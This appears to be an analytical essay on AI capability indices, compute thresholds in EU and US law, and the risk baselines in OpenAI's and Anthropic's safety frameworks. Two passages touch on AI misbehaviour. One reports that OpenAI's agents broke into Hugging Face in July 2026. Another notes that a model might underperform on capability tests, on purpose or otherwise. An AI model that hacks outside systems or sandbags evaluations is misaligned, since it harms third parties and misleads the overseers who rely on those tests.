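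However, the exchange rate between compute and capability isn't stable. Ho and colleagues estimate that, on average, ten times as much training compute adds about 0.39 units of ability, or roughly 9 ECI points, if the methods and data stay the same. Their estimate is 11 points for the LLaMA 2 family and fewer than 7 for LLaMA 3.1. To use the unit across years, a researcher would also need to know how much more efficient algorithms had become, and estimates of that vary widely.

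A unit can also suit the mathematics of scaling without measuring what people care about. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's Bradley-Terry strength, which determines the chance of winning. A player with twice an opponent's strength should win two games out of three. In chess, rating and strength can keep rising with compute, but the chance of beating a human champion can't go above 100%, and a cheap smartphone is already close to that. A stronger engine is therefore useful for beating other engines but not for beating people. Rating, strength and the chance of beating a champion all put players in the same order, but they space them differently. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that the right distances depend on how much each improvement is worth to the user, which benchmark designers rarely have in mind.

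### When the index or the test changes

Index makers revise their scales, much as METR revised its task suite. The same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and 53 on version 4.3, so the eight-point drop came from the new version of the index. A newer model that scored 58 on version 4.3 would look weaker than Astra if compared with Astra's old score, although it was five points ahead on the same version.

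Testing a single model on both versions isn't enough to determine how to convert the old scores. If that model scores eight points lower on the new version, every score might fall by eight points, which would turn a 40 into a 32, or every score might shrink in proportion, which would turn a 40 into about 35. Testing a second model would give a straight-line conversion, but checking whether a straight line is right would take at least a third.

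Epoch's scale has changed its anchor less visibly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* assigned 150 to GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting and described a rough plan to keep the anchors as new benchmarks arrived. The later edition assigns exactly 150.00 to GPT-5 at its high setting. If the high setting had scored 151 on the original scale, each old point above 130 would be worth 20/21 of a new one, and a model at 172 would drop to 170 without any change in its test results.

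Correcting a benchmark can distort an index. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems and reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. If a model had solved 40 of the original 50, and the seven removed problems all had wrong answer keys, its score would rise from 80% to 93%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that increase equals 12 index points, or almost a year of progress. An index maker can avoid the distortion by discarding the old scores, or by treating the two versions as separate benchmarks and linking them through models tested on both.

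The treatment of perfect scores can also magnify small changes near the top of a test. Zhu converts scores to logits and treats a perfect score as 99.9%, since the logit of 100% is infinite. On a 43-problem test, going from 42 correct answers to 43 then counts as much as going from 17% to 83%. Halving the adjustment barely changed Zhu's overall price index, because few scores are perfect, but the size of the adjustment could matter a great deal for a new model that gets nearly everything right.

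The notes page *Epoch AI* reports that Anthropic adapted Epoch's method to build an internal index, adding hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones because too few results connect the internal and public data.

### A safety commitment at 205 points

A proposal from November 2026 would tie safety commitments to a score of 205 on Epoch's scale. That is 55 points above GPT-5, or almost three times the distance between the two anchor models. If the leading models kept improving at the pace seen between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they would reach 205 in 2029.

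A statistical index of capability is attractive because it measures what models can do, however their developers achieved it, and has no maximum. A threshold in FLOP covers fewer capable models as algorithms improve, and a threshold on a single benchmark becomes useless once most models pass it.

But Epoch AI says that absolute values such as 205 are meaningless in isolation and that it may revisit the anchors. The one-point difference between GPT-5's settings in the earlier example would change 205 to about 201, enough to decide whether a commitment applied. This is the easiest problem to fix, because the commitment could name the edition of the index, the anchor models and the method, and require anyone who changes them to publish the converted threshold.

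A model at 205 points would be harder to measure. The formula predicts that it would score about 99% on WeirdML and almost exactly 100% on ARC-AGI. A model at 195 would score about 98% on WeirdML, only about one percentage point lower. Epoch AI also currently leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, so a model at 205 might have no official value until someone built much harder tests.

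Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them. If the difficulty of those new tests near 205 were also overestimated, the first models to pass them would appear more capable than they were, and the commitment would apply too early.

It is also unclear what a model scoring 205 could do. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that held for the 55 points between GPT-5 and 205, the horizon would grow from GPT-5's three and a half hours or so to some 7,300 hours, more than three years of full-time work. If a doubling took 6 points instead, the horizon would be about one year of full-time work. METR cannot measure horizons anywhere near as long as either.

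The most important objection is that the index measures broad capability, and a dangerous skill can be narrow. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. A model trained mainly to break into computer systems could score well below 205 and still be more dangerous than a general model that scores higher than 205. A score of 205 could reasonably trigger closer testing, but a lower score would be a poor reason to skip tests of specific dangerous skills.

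## Should compute thresholds in law be lowered, raised or left alone?

A developer can get a score such as 205 points on Epoch's index only after training and testing a model. Lawmakers who want earlier notice need a number the developer can work out in advance, and most of them have chosen training compute. Heim and Koessler defend that choice in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and a cloud provider can check it. Evading the threshold is hard because a developer who cuts compute usually gets a weaker model. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold exempts small developers.

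The set of models that a fixed compute threshold covers changes over time for two reasons. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so more and more models exceed the threshold. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so increasingly capable models fall below it.

### The thresholds and who can change them

Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can try to show that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds,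 such as its number of users.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Companies developing models above it had to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state bills continued to use the 10^26 figure.

| Law | Compute threshold | Money test | Who can change the numbers |
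|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | none | European Commission |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | none | Secretary of Commerce |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | 10^26 | training cost above $100 million | a state agency, yearly from 2027 |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | 10^26 | revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | the legislature |

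SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026). New York's RAISE Act also uses a compute threshold of 10^26, while Illinois's SB 315 has a revenue test.

An early version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to a California Assembly analysis. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators removed that power, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold, according to a later Assembly analysis. Under the final law, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions each year from 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) says in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the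 frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and require another law.

The EU gave its regulator more freedom but unclear directions. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art", and mentions algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as reasons. Elsewhere, the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler take this to mean the most advanced models at any given time, because a law that meant the models of a particular year would have named the year. On that reading, the threshold should rise with the frontier. But algorithmic improvements can also be a reason to lower it. More efficient hardware lets more developers afford a run of 10^25 FLOP but doesn't change what the run can produce.

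The rules for counting compute can matter as much as the threshold itself. A recital of the AI Act includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main pretraining run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining and 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning would exceed the EU threshold under the Act's method but not under Heim and Koessler's.

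### Why better algorithms point in both directions

Suppose a regulator sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP because experts have begun to worry about models trained with that much compute. A few years later, developers can build equally capable models with much less, so the regulator has to lower the threshold to keep covering them. But better algorithms and cheaper chips also let start-ups and universities build such models. A lower threshold would put many of them under rules written for a handful of rich companies, and the regulator would have to supervise them all. The regulator would need to raise the threshold to keep the rules focused on large developers. Heim and Koessler call this a regulatory dilemma.

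Cheaper chips alone don't make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP more dangerous, but they let more developers train one. A regulator who raises the threshold for this reason saves developers and officials work but accepts more risk.

Heim and Koessler add that the rate of algorithmic progress sets only an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall. The danger of a given capability depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society has prepared. To see how this works, let K be the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous enough to regulate, measured with the methods of a base year. Let A be the efficiency gained since that year. The threshold in physical FLOP should then be

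T = K / A

If A triples every year and K stays the same, the threshold should fall by two thirds a year. If better defences double K every year, it should fall by only one third a year. If K quadruples every year, the threshold should rise by a third a year, even though algorithms are getting better.

The upper limit holds only if K doesn't fall. Heim and Koessler mention that the number of attackers could grow and that AI could help attackers more than it helps defenders. In either case, a capability that was tolerable in the base year could become dangerous, and the threshold would have to fall faster than algorithms improve. Cheaper inference could have the same effect on tasks where extra tokens improve a model's results.

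Better evidence can also change K. In 2023, regulators covered large models because such models *might* be dangerous. If years of use show that models of a certain size do little serious harm, that is a good reason to raise the threshold. Heim and Koessler expect a precautionary threshold to rise in this way, and they recommended reviewing the US figure at least every couple of months.

### How many models each threshold covers

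The number of models above a threshold indicates how much work a regulator faces. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that number to the end of 2028. It compares *absolute thresholds*, such as 10^25 FLOP, with *frontier-connected thresholds*, which move with the largest training run to date. Its main example of a frontier-connected threshold covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run.

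They first projected the total compute that developers would use for AI. They had two estimates of its annual growth, 3.4-fold from one source and 6.3-fold from historical data. They gave the first estimate three times as much weight, which produced a median of about 4.1-fold. They then assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments, running models for customers and other uses.

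The last step was to divide the training compute among models of different sizes. Using 296 models from 2017 to 2023, Kumar and Manning found that the share of compute spent on models up to size m was roughly

share = (m / M)^k

where M is the size of the year's largest model and k is between 0.9 and 1.1. With k at 1, 90% of the compute goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They also assumed that the largest model would take between 5% and 50% of all training compute, and drew many random scenarios within these ranges.

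| Absolute threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The frontier-connected threshold covers a median of 14 to 16 new models each year, with an interval of 6 to 35, whereas the table gives running totals. At 15 models a year, it would cover about 60 over four years, compared with roughly 135 models added above the absolute threshold of 10^25 FLOP between April 2025 and the end of 2028. The absolute threshold therefore adds a little more than twice as many models over the whole period, and the number it adds rises each year, while the frontier-connected threshold adds about the same number each year.

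A simplified version of the model shows why. If k is 1 and the largest model uses a share s of all training compute, the number of models within a factor of ten of it is

ln 10 / s, or about 2.3 / s

At a share of 15%, that comes to 15 models. This number doesn't depend on total compute, so it stays the same however fast spending grows. Each further tenfold band below the largest model also contains about 15 models. Every time the largest run grows tenfold, another band moves above a fixed threshold, and the yearly number of covered models rises by 15.

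The stable forecast therefore depends heavily on how concentrated the industry is. A share of 5% would put the forecast at 46 models, and a share of 50% at fewer than 5. If many companies start training models near the frontier, a frontier-connected threshold will also cover more of them.

Kumar and Manning warn that their figures aren't counts of regulated models. For example, the EU wouldn't regulate models sold only in China, but might regulate companies that modify someone else's model. Their data include only notable models, so the figures probably undercount smaller ones. Readers also can't learn much about small firms from a count of models, because one large company can release ten.

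### Four ways to update a threshold

Suppose a law sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP when the largest training run uses 10^26. Each year, algorithms become three times as efficient, the largest run grows fourfold, and computation gets a third cheaper. After three years, the threshold would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to cover the same level of capability, rise to about 3.4 × 10^25 to cover the same training cost, or rise to 6.4 × 10^26 to stay at a tenth of the largest run.

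| What stays constant | Threshold after three years | The same threshold in starting-year FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The number | 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| The capability | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10^25 |
| The distance from the largest run | 6.4 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^28 |
| The cost of training | 3.4 × 10^25 | 9.1 × 10^26 |

The last column adjusts for better algorithms, so it shows how capable a model has to be before the law applies. Under the fixed number, the law first applies to models that would have needed 27 times as much compute in the starting year. The highest threshold is about 1,700 times the lowest.

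Leaving a threshold alone lets a company know months before a training run which rules will apply. A fixed number is also hard to manipulate. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a critic who rejected a federal bill because a regulator could later change its thresholds. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary too widely to support a formula that adjusts the threshold automatically, and a fixed number limits the damage from poor estimates.

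But a fixed threshold covers more training runs each year as compute gets cheaper. A developer whose runs stay the same size keeps the same legal status, while the regulator's workload grows. Legal certainty is a stronger reason to schedule changes and announce them well in advance than to rule them out.

**Lowering the threshold** would keep it tied to a fixed level of capability. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon is just as dangerous if its developer used 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25. A law aimed at a particular dangerous skill should therefore lower its threshold as that skill takes less compute to produce.

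This argument works only if the original threshold marked a dangerous capability. The EU's figure covered models like GPT-4, which the public has now used for more than three years. Lowering it as smaller training runs reach GPT-4's capability would bring in many developers and reveal little that regulators don't already know. The American order set its threshold at 10^26 to cover future models with unknown abilities, and as of July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above it. The case for lowering the American threshold is better, since a smaller run can now produce abilities that nobody had seen in 2023.

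A threshold that rises with the frontier keeps regulation focused on the newest and largest models. These are usually the least understood, and a regulator with a small staff learns most by studying them. Heim and Koessler thought models above the existing frontier were the most important to cover. A rising threshold also exempts companies that only repeat what larger ones did two years earlier.

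An old model doesn't become safer when someone else trains a bigger one, but a threshold tied to the largest training run can stop covering it. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, and the largest run jumps from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. A model of 5 × 10^26 loses its coverage that day, although neither the model nor its users have changed. Companies would also need to know how much compute their most secretive rival has used. A regulator could collect those figures and publish a new threshold once a year, and could keep older models covered until there was evidence that they were safe. Heim and Koessler say that even an automatic threshold needs a regulator with the power to correct it.

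California's bill SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act*, covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The bill adjusted its dollar amounts each year using California's consumer price index. That index tracks household expenses such as rent and food, which generally rise while the price of computation falls.

At $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. If the price of computation falls by a third each year and consumer prices rise 3%, the same run costs $93 million a year later, below the inflation-adjusted limit of $103 million. After three years, a developer could use 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP without exceeding the dollar limit. The bill's inflation clause would have made the threshold rise slightly faster in FLOP, although lawmakers may have thought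 the clause held it steady. According to the California Legislature's summary, the bill also required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model each year, so officials could have responded to part of this rise.

A revenue test measures whether a developer can afford to comply instead of what a training run costs. Under SB 53, every developer of a model above 10^26 operations has some duties, but only those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a full safety framework, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. This protects small firms and lets lawmakers set the compute threshold according to risk. But a revenue test can miss a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of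 Representatives in July 2026, would address this by considering resources as well as revenue, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

### Could tested capability replace compute?

Some critics reject the search for a better number. Heim and Koessler discuss a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and argued that thresholds based on it could quickly become obsolete. Jackson (2025) reports in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* that when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it targeted large models whatever their risk. The experts he then asked for advice agreed in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that size wasn't enough, and wanted lawmakers to consider evaluations of risk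 and how widely people use a model.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker expects too much of the threshold. They would use compute as a first filter to pick out models for a closer look, then base the developer's obligations on tests of the model. A false alarm means some extra paperwork and testing, and the developer can drop any precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. They also think the link between compute and capability weakens gradually, which leaves time to adjust.

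Replacing the filter with capability tests would create other problems. A model can't be tested before it exists. Small changes in a question's wording can change the result, and failing to find a skill doesn't prove the model lacks it. A company could choose easy tests or train a model to do badly on them, and a model might perform below its ability without being trained to. Someone would also have to decide which of the thousands of new models to test, a choice now based on compute.

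Effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms, is a possible compromise, but Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use it yet because there is no agreement on which performance measure it should refer to or at what stage to measure it. Companies might also have to reveal secrets about their methods to prove their figures. Heim and Koessler think a standard version could one day do for AI what GDP per person does for economies, but for now they recommend it only for companies' internal use.

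Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds as a filter answers Hooker's first point better than her second, because a rough proxy can still be a useful filter, but an outdated number is a poor one unless someone updates it. The filter also misses every dangerous model below the threshold, and later tests can't catch those models if the law doesn't require them to be tested. Heim and Koessler expected improvements after pretraining to be worth about 5 to 20 times more compute, and suggested a safety margin of about a factor of ten. A regulator concerned about models at 10^26 operations and above would therefore have set the threshold at 10^25.

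### The argument in Brussels

The EU's experience shows how hard it is to use a power to update a threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025.

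By April 2026, the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months, just as the rules became enforceable in August. The Commission already has the legal power to change the threshold without waiting for a wider reform of EU digital law.

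Raising the threshold to 10^26 would roughly restore the position relative to the frontier that the EU chose in 2024. Heim and Koessler then placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26, and described covering models in the band below it as very cautious. If leading runs have now reached 10^27, the 10^25 threshold is at the bottom of the band below the current frontier. Raising it would help mid-sized European developers, but it would also exempt models more capable than those the law was written for. The Commission would have to show that experience has made those models less worrying, and the growth of the largest runs isn't evidence of that.

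### The American fight over 10^25

American politicians argued in late 2026 about a compute threshold at the EU's level. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes a draft federal bill Anthropic had circulated, which would let a judge halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own proposals for Congress. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that they include compulsory testing and a power to block training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass certain limits and its safeguards haven't kept up.

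David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, criticized a proposed 10^25 FLOP cutoff the same day. He said it was about a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP used for leading models and that compliance costs would burden small firms most, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The cutoff seems to come from Anthropic's draft, although EconoTimes doesn't name the proposal.

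Sacks has a point about cost. At the $2 hourly rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and one of 10^27 costs $1.4 billion. If testing and paperwork came to $1 million per model, they would add 7% to the cost of the smaller run and less than 0.1% to that of the larger one. A company that spends $14 million on one run could easily be a start-up. If computation keeps getting a third cheaper each year, the same run will cost about $4 million in three years. A revenue test like California's would remove most of this burden without raising the compute threshold.

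The comparison with the largest runs is less persuasive, because it shows that 10^25 FLOP is far behind the frontier but not that models of that size are harmless. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has reportedly said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If so, many of the year's most capable models fall below California's threshold for a "frontier model". Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained, or started to train, one model above the threshold, but SB 53 requires a transparency report only for models above it.

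In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. The state said that the attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That threshold depends on harm, such as deaths and injuries, and not on compute, so even a compute threshold of zero would not have made the attack reportable. Advocates want the harm threshold lowered, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, a state panel recommended wider incident reporting, licensed auditors and emergency shutdown powers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

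Lowering the 2023 American threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would be a fairly modest adjustment for algorithmic progress. It assumes that algorithms became about 2.1 times as efficient each year for just over three years, which is slower than most published estimates. If they became three times as efficient each year, the adjusted threshold would be about 3 × 10^24. Whether Congress should make that adjustment depends on whether the abilities that officials feared in 2023 have proved dangerous. The agents' attacks on real companies suggest that some of them have, at least in cybersecurity.

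## Should developers' risk thresholds refer to a fixed date?

AI companies also set their own risk thresholds. Most describe something a model might help a person do, such as make a biological weapon, and the company promises stronger safeguards once a model can give that help. To judge whether a model helps, the company needs a *baseline*, which is either what people could do without the model or how fast research went before it.

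A company can measure a new model's risk against the tools available on a fixed date, or it can update that baseline as other AI tools spread. Suppose a new model explains a laboratory procedure well, but no better than a free model from last year. The new model adds nothing compared with today's tools, but a great deal compared with those of 2021, before chatbots came into wide use.

### Which baselines have dates

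OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, beyond what they could get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

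OpenAI's risk thresholds for AI research use 2024 as the baseline. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable engineer as an assistant, relative to "those researchers' 2024 baseline". Researchers who joined the company later have no such baseline, so OpenAI would have to estimate one. A model can reach the Critical threshold by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

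OpenAI also requires that any harm it tracks be "net new", meaning that the same type of attacker could not currently cause it at the same scale and cost with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI gives tools "available as of 2021" only as an example, so the baseline could be either today's non-frontier tools or the tools of 2021. An open-weight model released after 2021 that is no longer frontier AI would count as an existing tool only under the first reading. Because the rule includes cost, a harm that was possible in 2021 for $10 million could still count as net new if AI cut the price to $10,000.

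The cybersecurity thresholds have no date. They refer to "existing bottlenecks" in attacks and to well-defended systems, both of which change. If defenders fix more flaws, a model that could break into many such systems this year might fail next year. Undated thresholds make sense for tracking risk, but models assessed in different years may face different standards. OpenAI classed Astra as its first Critical model for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

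OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU law, mixes dated and undated baselines. The lowest tier for chemical, biological and nuclear risk covers models that offer minimal advantage over public information or search engines, with no date given. The next tier keeps the 2021 baseline. As search engines add AI-written answers, the same model could fit both descriptions.

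The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses a dated baseline for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it for work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means. Anthropic's baseline therefore includes help from GPT-4, unlike OpenAI's 2021 baseline for known threats.

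| Threshold | Baseline | Dated? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, known biological and chemical threats | tools of 2021 | yes |
| OpenAI, AI research | its researchers and its progress in 2024 | yes |
| OpenAI, cyberattacks | existing bottlenecks and defences | no |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | best AI models of 2023, as an example | yes |
| Anthropic, known weapons | none stated | no |
| Anthropic, pace of AI progress | the expected pace and the fastest earlier pace | no |

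OpenAI may not keep the dates in its safety framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building.

OpenAI's newest proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safeguards improve and "as human capabilities grow". OpenAI doesn't specify whether human capabilities include what people can do with AI. If they do, each better model could justify a higher limit for the next one. OpenAI suggests defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, which Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes as a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity on a fixed text stays comparable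 over time, but someone would still have to decide which value puts a model too far beyond people.

Anthropic once used effective compute to decide when to test its models. This measure adjusts physical compute for better algorithms. Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic ran a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. This trigger now appears only in the policy's changelog. Anthropic instead publishes a risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model.

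The change may have made little difference to the timing. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in an example Anthropic uses, fourfold growth takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would come first. Anthropic had already dropped a related 2023 rule that required tests to leave a sixfold safety margin in effective compute. Anthropic (2026) explains in its update log that its methods couldn't predict such a margin with confidence.

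### Small additions and a large total

*Marginal risk* is the risk that one release adds to what already exists, and *cumulative risk* is the total from all releases. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a dangerous procedure with the tools of 2021, and a policy requires strong safeguards on any model that raises this rate by more than 2 percentage points. Five companies then release models without strong safeguards.

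| Model | Success rate after release | Gain over the latest tools (points) | Gain over 2021 tools (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 8% | 1.5 | 3 |
| C | 9.5% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| D | 11% | 1.5 | 6 |
| E | 11% | 0 | 6 |

If the companies update the baseline after every release, all five models pass, although the success rate more than doubles. If they keep the 2021 baseline, only model A passes.

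The company that made E can reasonably object to the 2021 baseline, because model D already offers the same help and blocking E would leave the success rate at 11%. Strong safeguards would inconvenience E's honest users without stopping anyone who could switch to D.

But once E is on the market, D's company can make the same complaint. The rate falls only if both models are withdrawn, in which case it drops to 9.5%. A purely marginal test can therefore clear every model that contributes to a serious risk. Each company controls only its own model, but a regulator can restrict both.

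Updating the baseline can also allow a developer to remove safeguards from a model that is as capable as before. A model that gave novices meaningful help in 2025 gives them nothing extra once an equivalent is free, so it falls below the threshold. It would stay above the threshold if the baseline were frozen.

However, testers who use a frozen baseline can mistake the effects of other changes for the effects of AI. Suppose cheaper laboratory equipment raised novices' success rate from 5% in 2021 to 7.5% today. If testers compared a model's users with the 2021 novices, even a useless model would appear to exceed the 2-point limit. Testers can avoid this by giving both groups today's equipment and restricting only the information and software available to the comparison group.

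Small additions are also hard to measure. A trial needs about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 6.5%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 5% to 11% takes about 320 per group. A company that compared each model only with its predecessor could run a long series of fairly large trials, find no significant effect in any, and miss a doubling of the success rate.

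This is a strong reason to use a fixed baseline when deciding whether a type of model needs safeguards. An updated baseline helps determine whether one company's restraint would reduce the danger while its rivals' models remain available.

### When a rival releases a similar model

OpenAI uses both a fixed and a current baseline. Its biological threshold stays tied to 2021, but its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm what the rival has done and conclude that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

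Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could argue that attackers will use the rival's model anyway, so stopping only 60% would add little risk. OpenAI's conditions would keep its safeguards from becoming weaker than the rival's. But if every other company reasoned the same way, one careless company could lower everyone's safeguards to just above its own level.

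In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It argued that if only careful companies paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. It now publishes recommendations for the whole industry but doesn't commit to following them if other developers don't.

Some of Anthropic's remaining commitments depend on its rivals. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model capable of automating AI research, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. That commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed those measures.

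Anthropic must also acknowledge when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If the argument that a model adds little risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. These rules make it harder for the company to hide a growing total risk behind small increases, but they don't set a level at which it must stop. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI prefers honesty about these constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

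### Has AI doubled the pace of AI progress?

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Cheaper compute alone can bring a model within that limit. A system that could do all the work at 20 times the cost of the staff would cross the threshold if its running costs fell to a quarter.

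Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress sped up dramatically. It would have to observe or expect a pace that is double two others:

- the pace it would expect without significant help from AI
- the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help

Automation must also plausibly be responsible for much of the increase, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

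Doubling the pace of AI progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency normally each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold. If physical compute still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress. Doubling researchers' productivity might therefore fall well short of doubling the pace.

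The February version of Anthropic's policy had a dated baseline. According to the company's update log, it referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in overall capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. The July version does not mention any years.

The choice of baseline could nearly double the threshold. Ho and colleagues estimated that leading models gained 0.35 units a year on their capability index before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. If the slower pace held from 2018, the average for 2018 to 2024 was about 0.39, and a threshold of twice that average is 0.77. The pace since April 2024 would already be about 90% of that threshold, whatever its cause. If the baseline is instead the fastest earlier pace, and 0.69 counts as that pace, the threshold becomes 1.38. Both thresholds are rough estimates.

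To see why Anthropic compares progress with both an expected pace and a past pace, suppose the fastest pace before significant AI help was 13 index points a year.

| Scenario | Pace without AI help | Actual pace | Compared with expected pace | Compared with fastest earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the pace | 13 | 26 | 2 times | 2 times |
| AI offsets a slowdown | 5 | 13 | 2.6 times | the same |
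| Bigger budgets double the pace | 26 | 26 | the same | 2 times |

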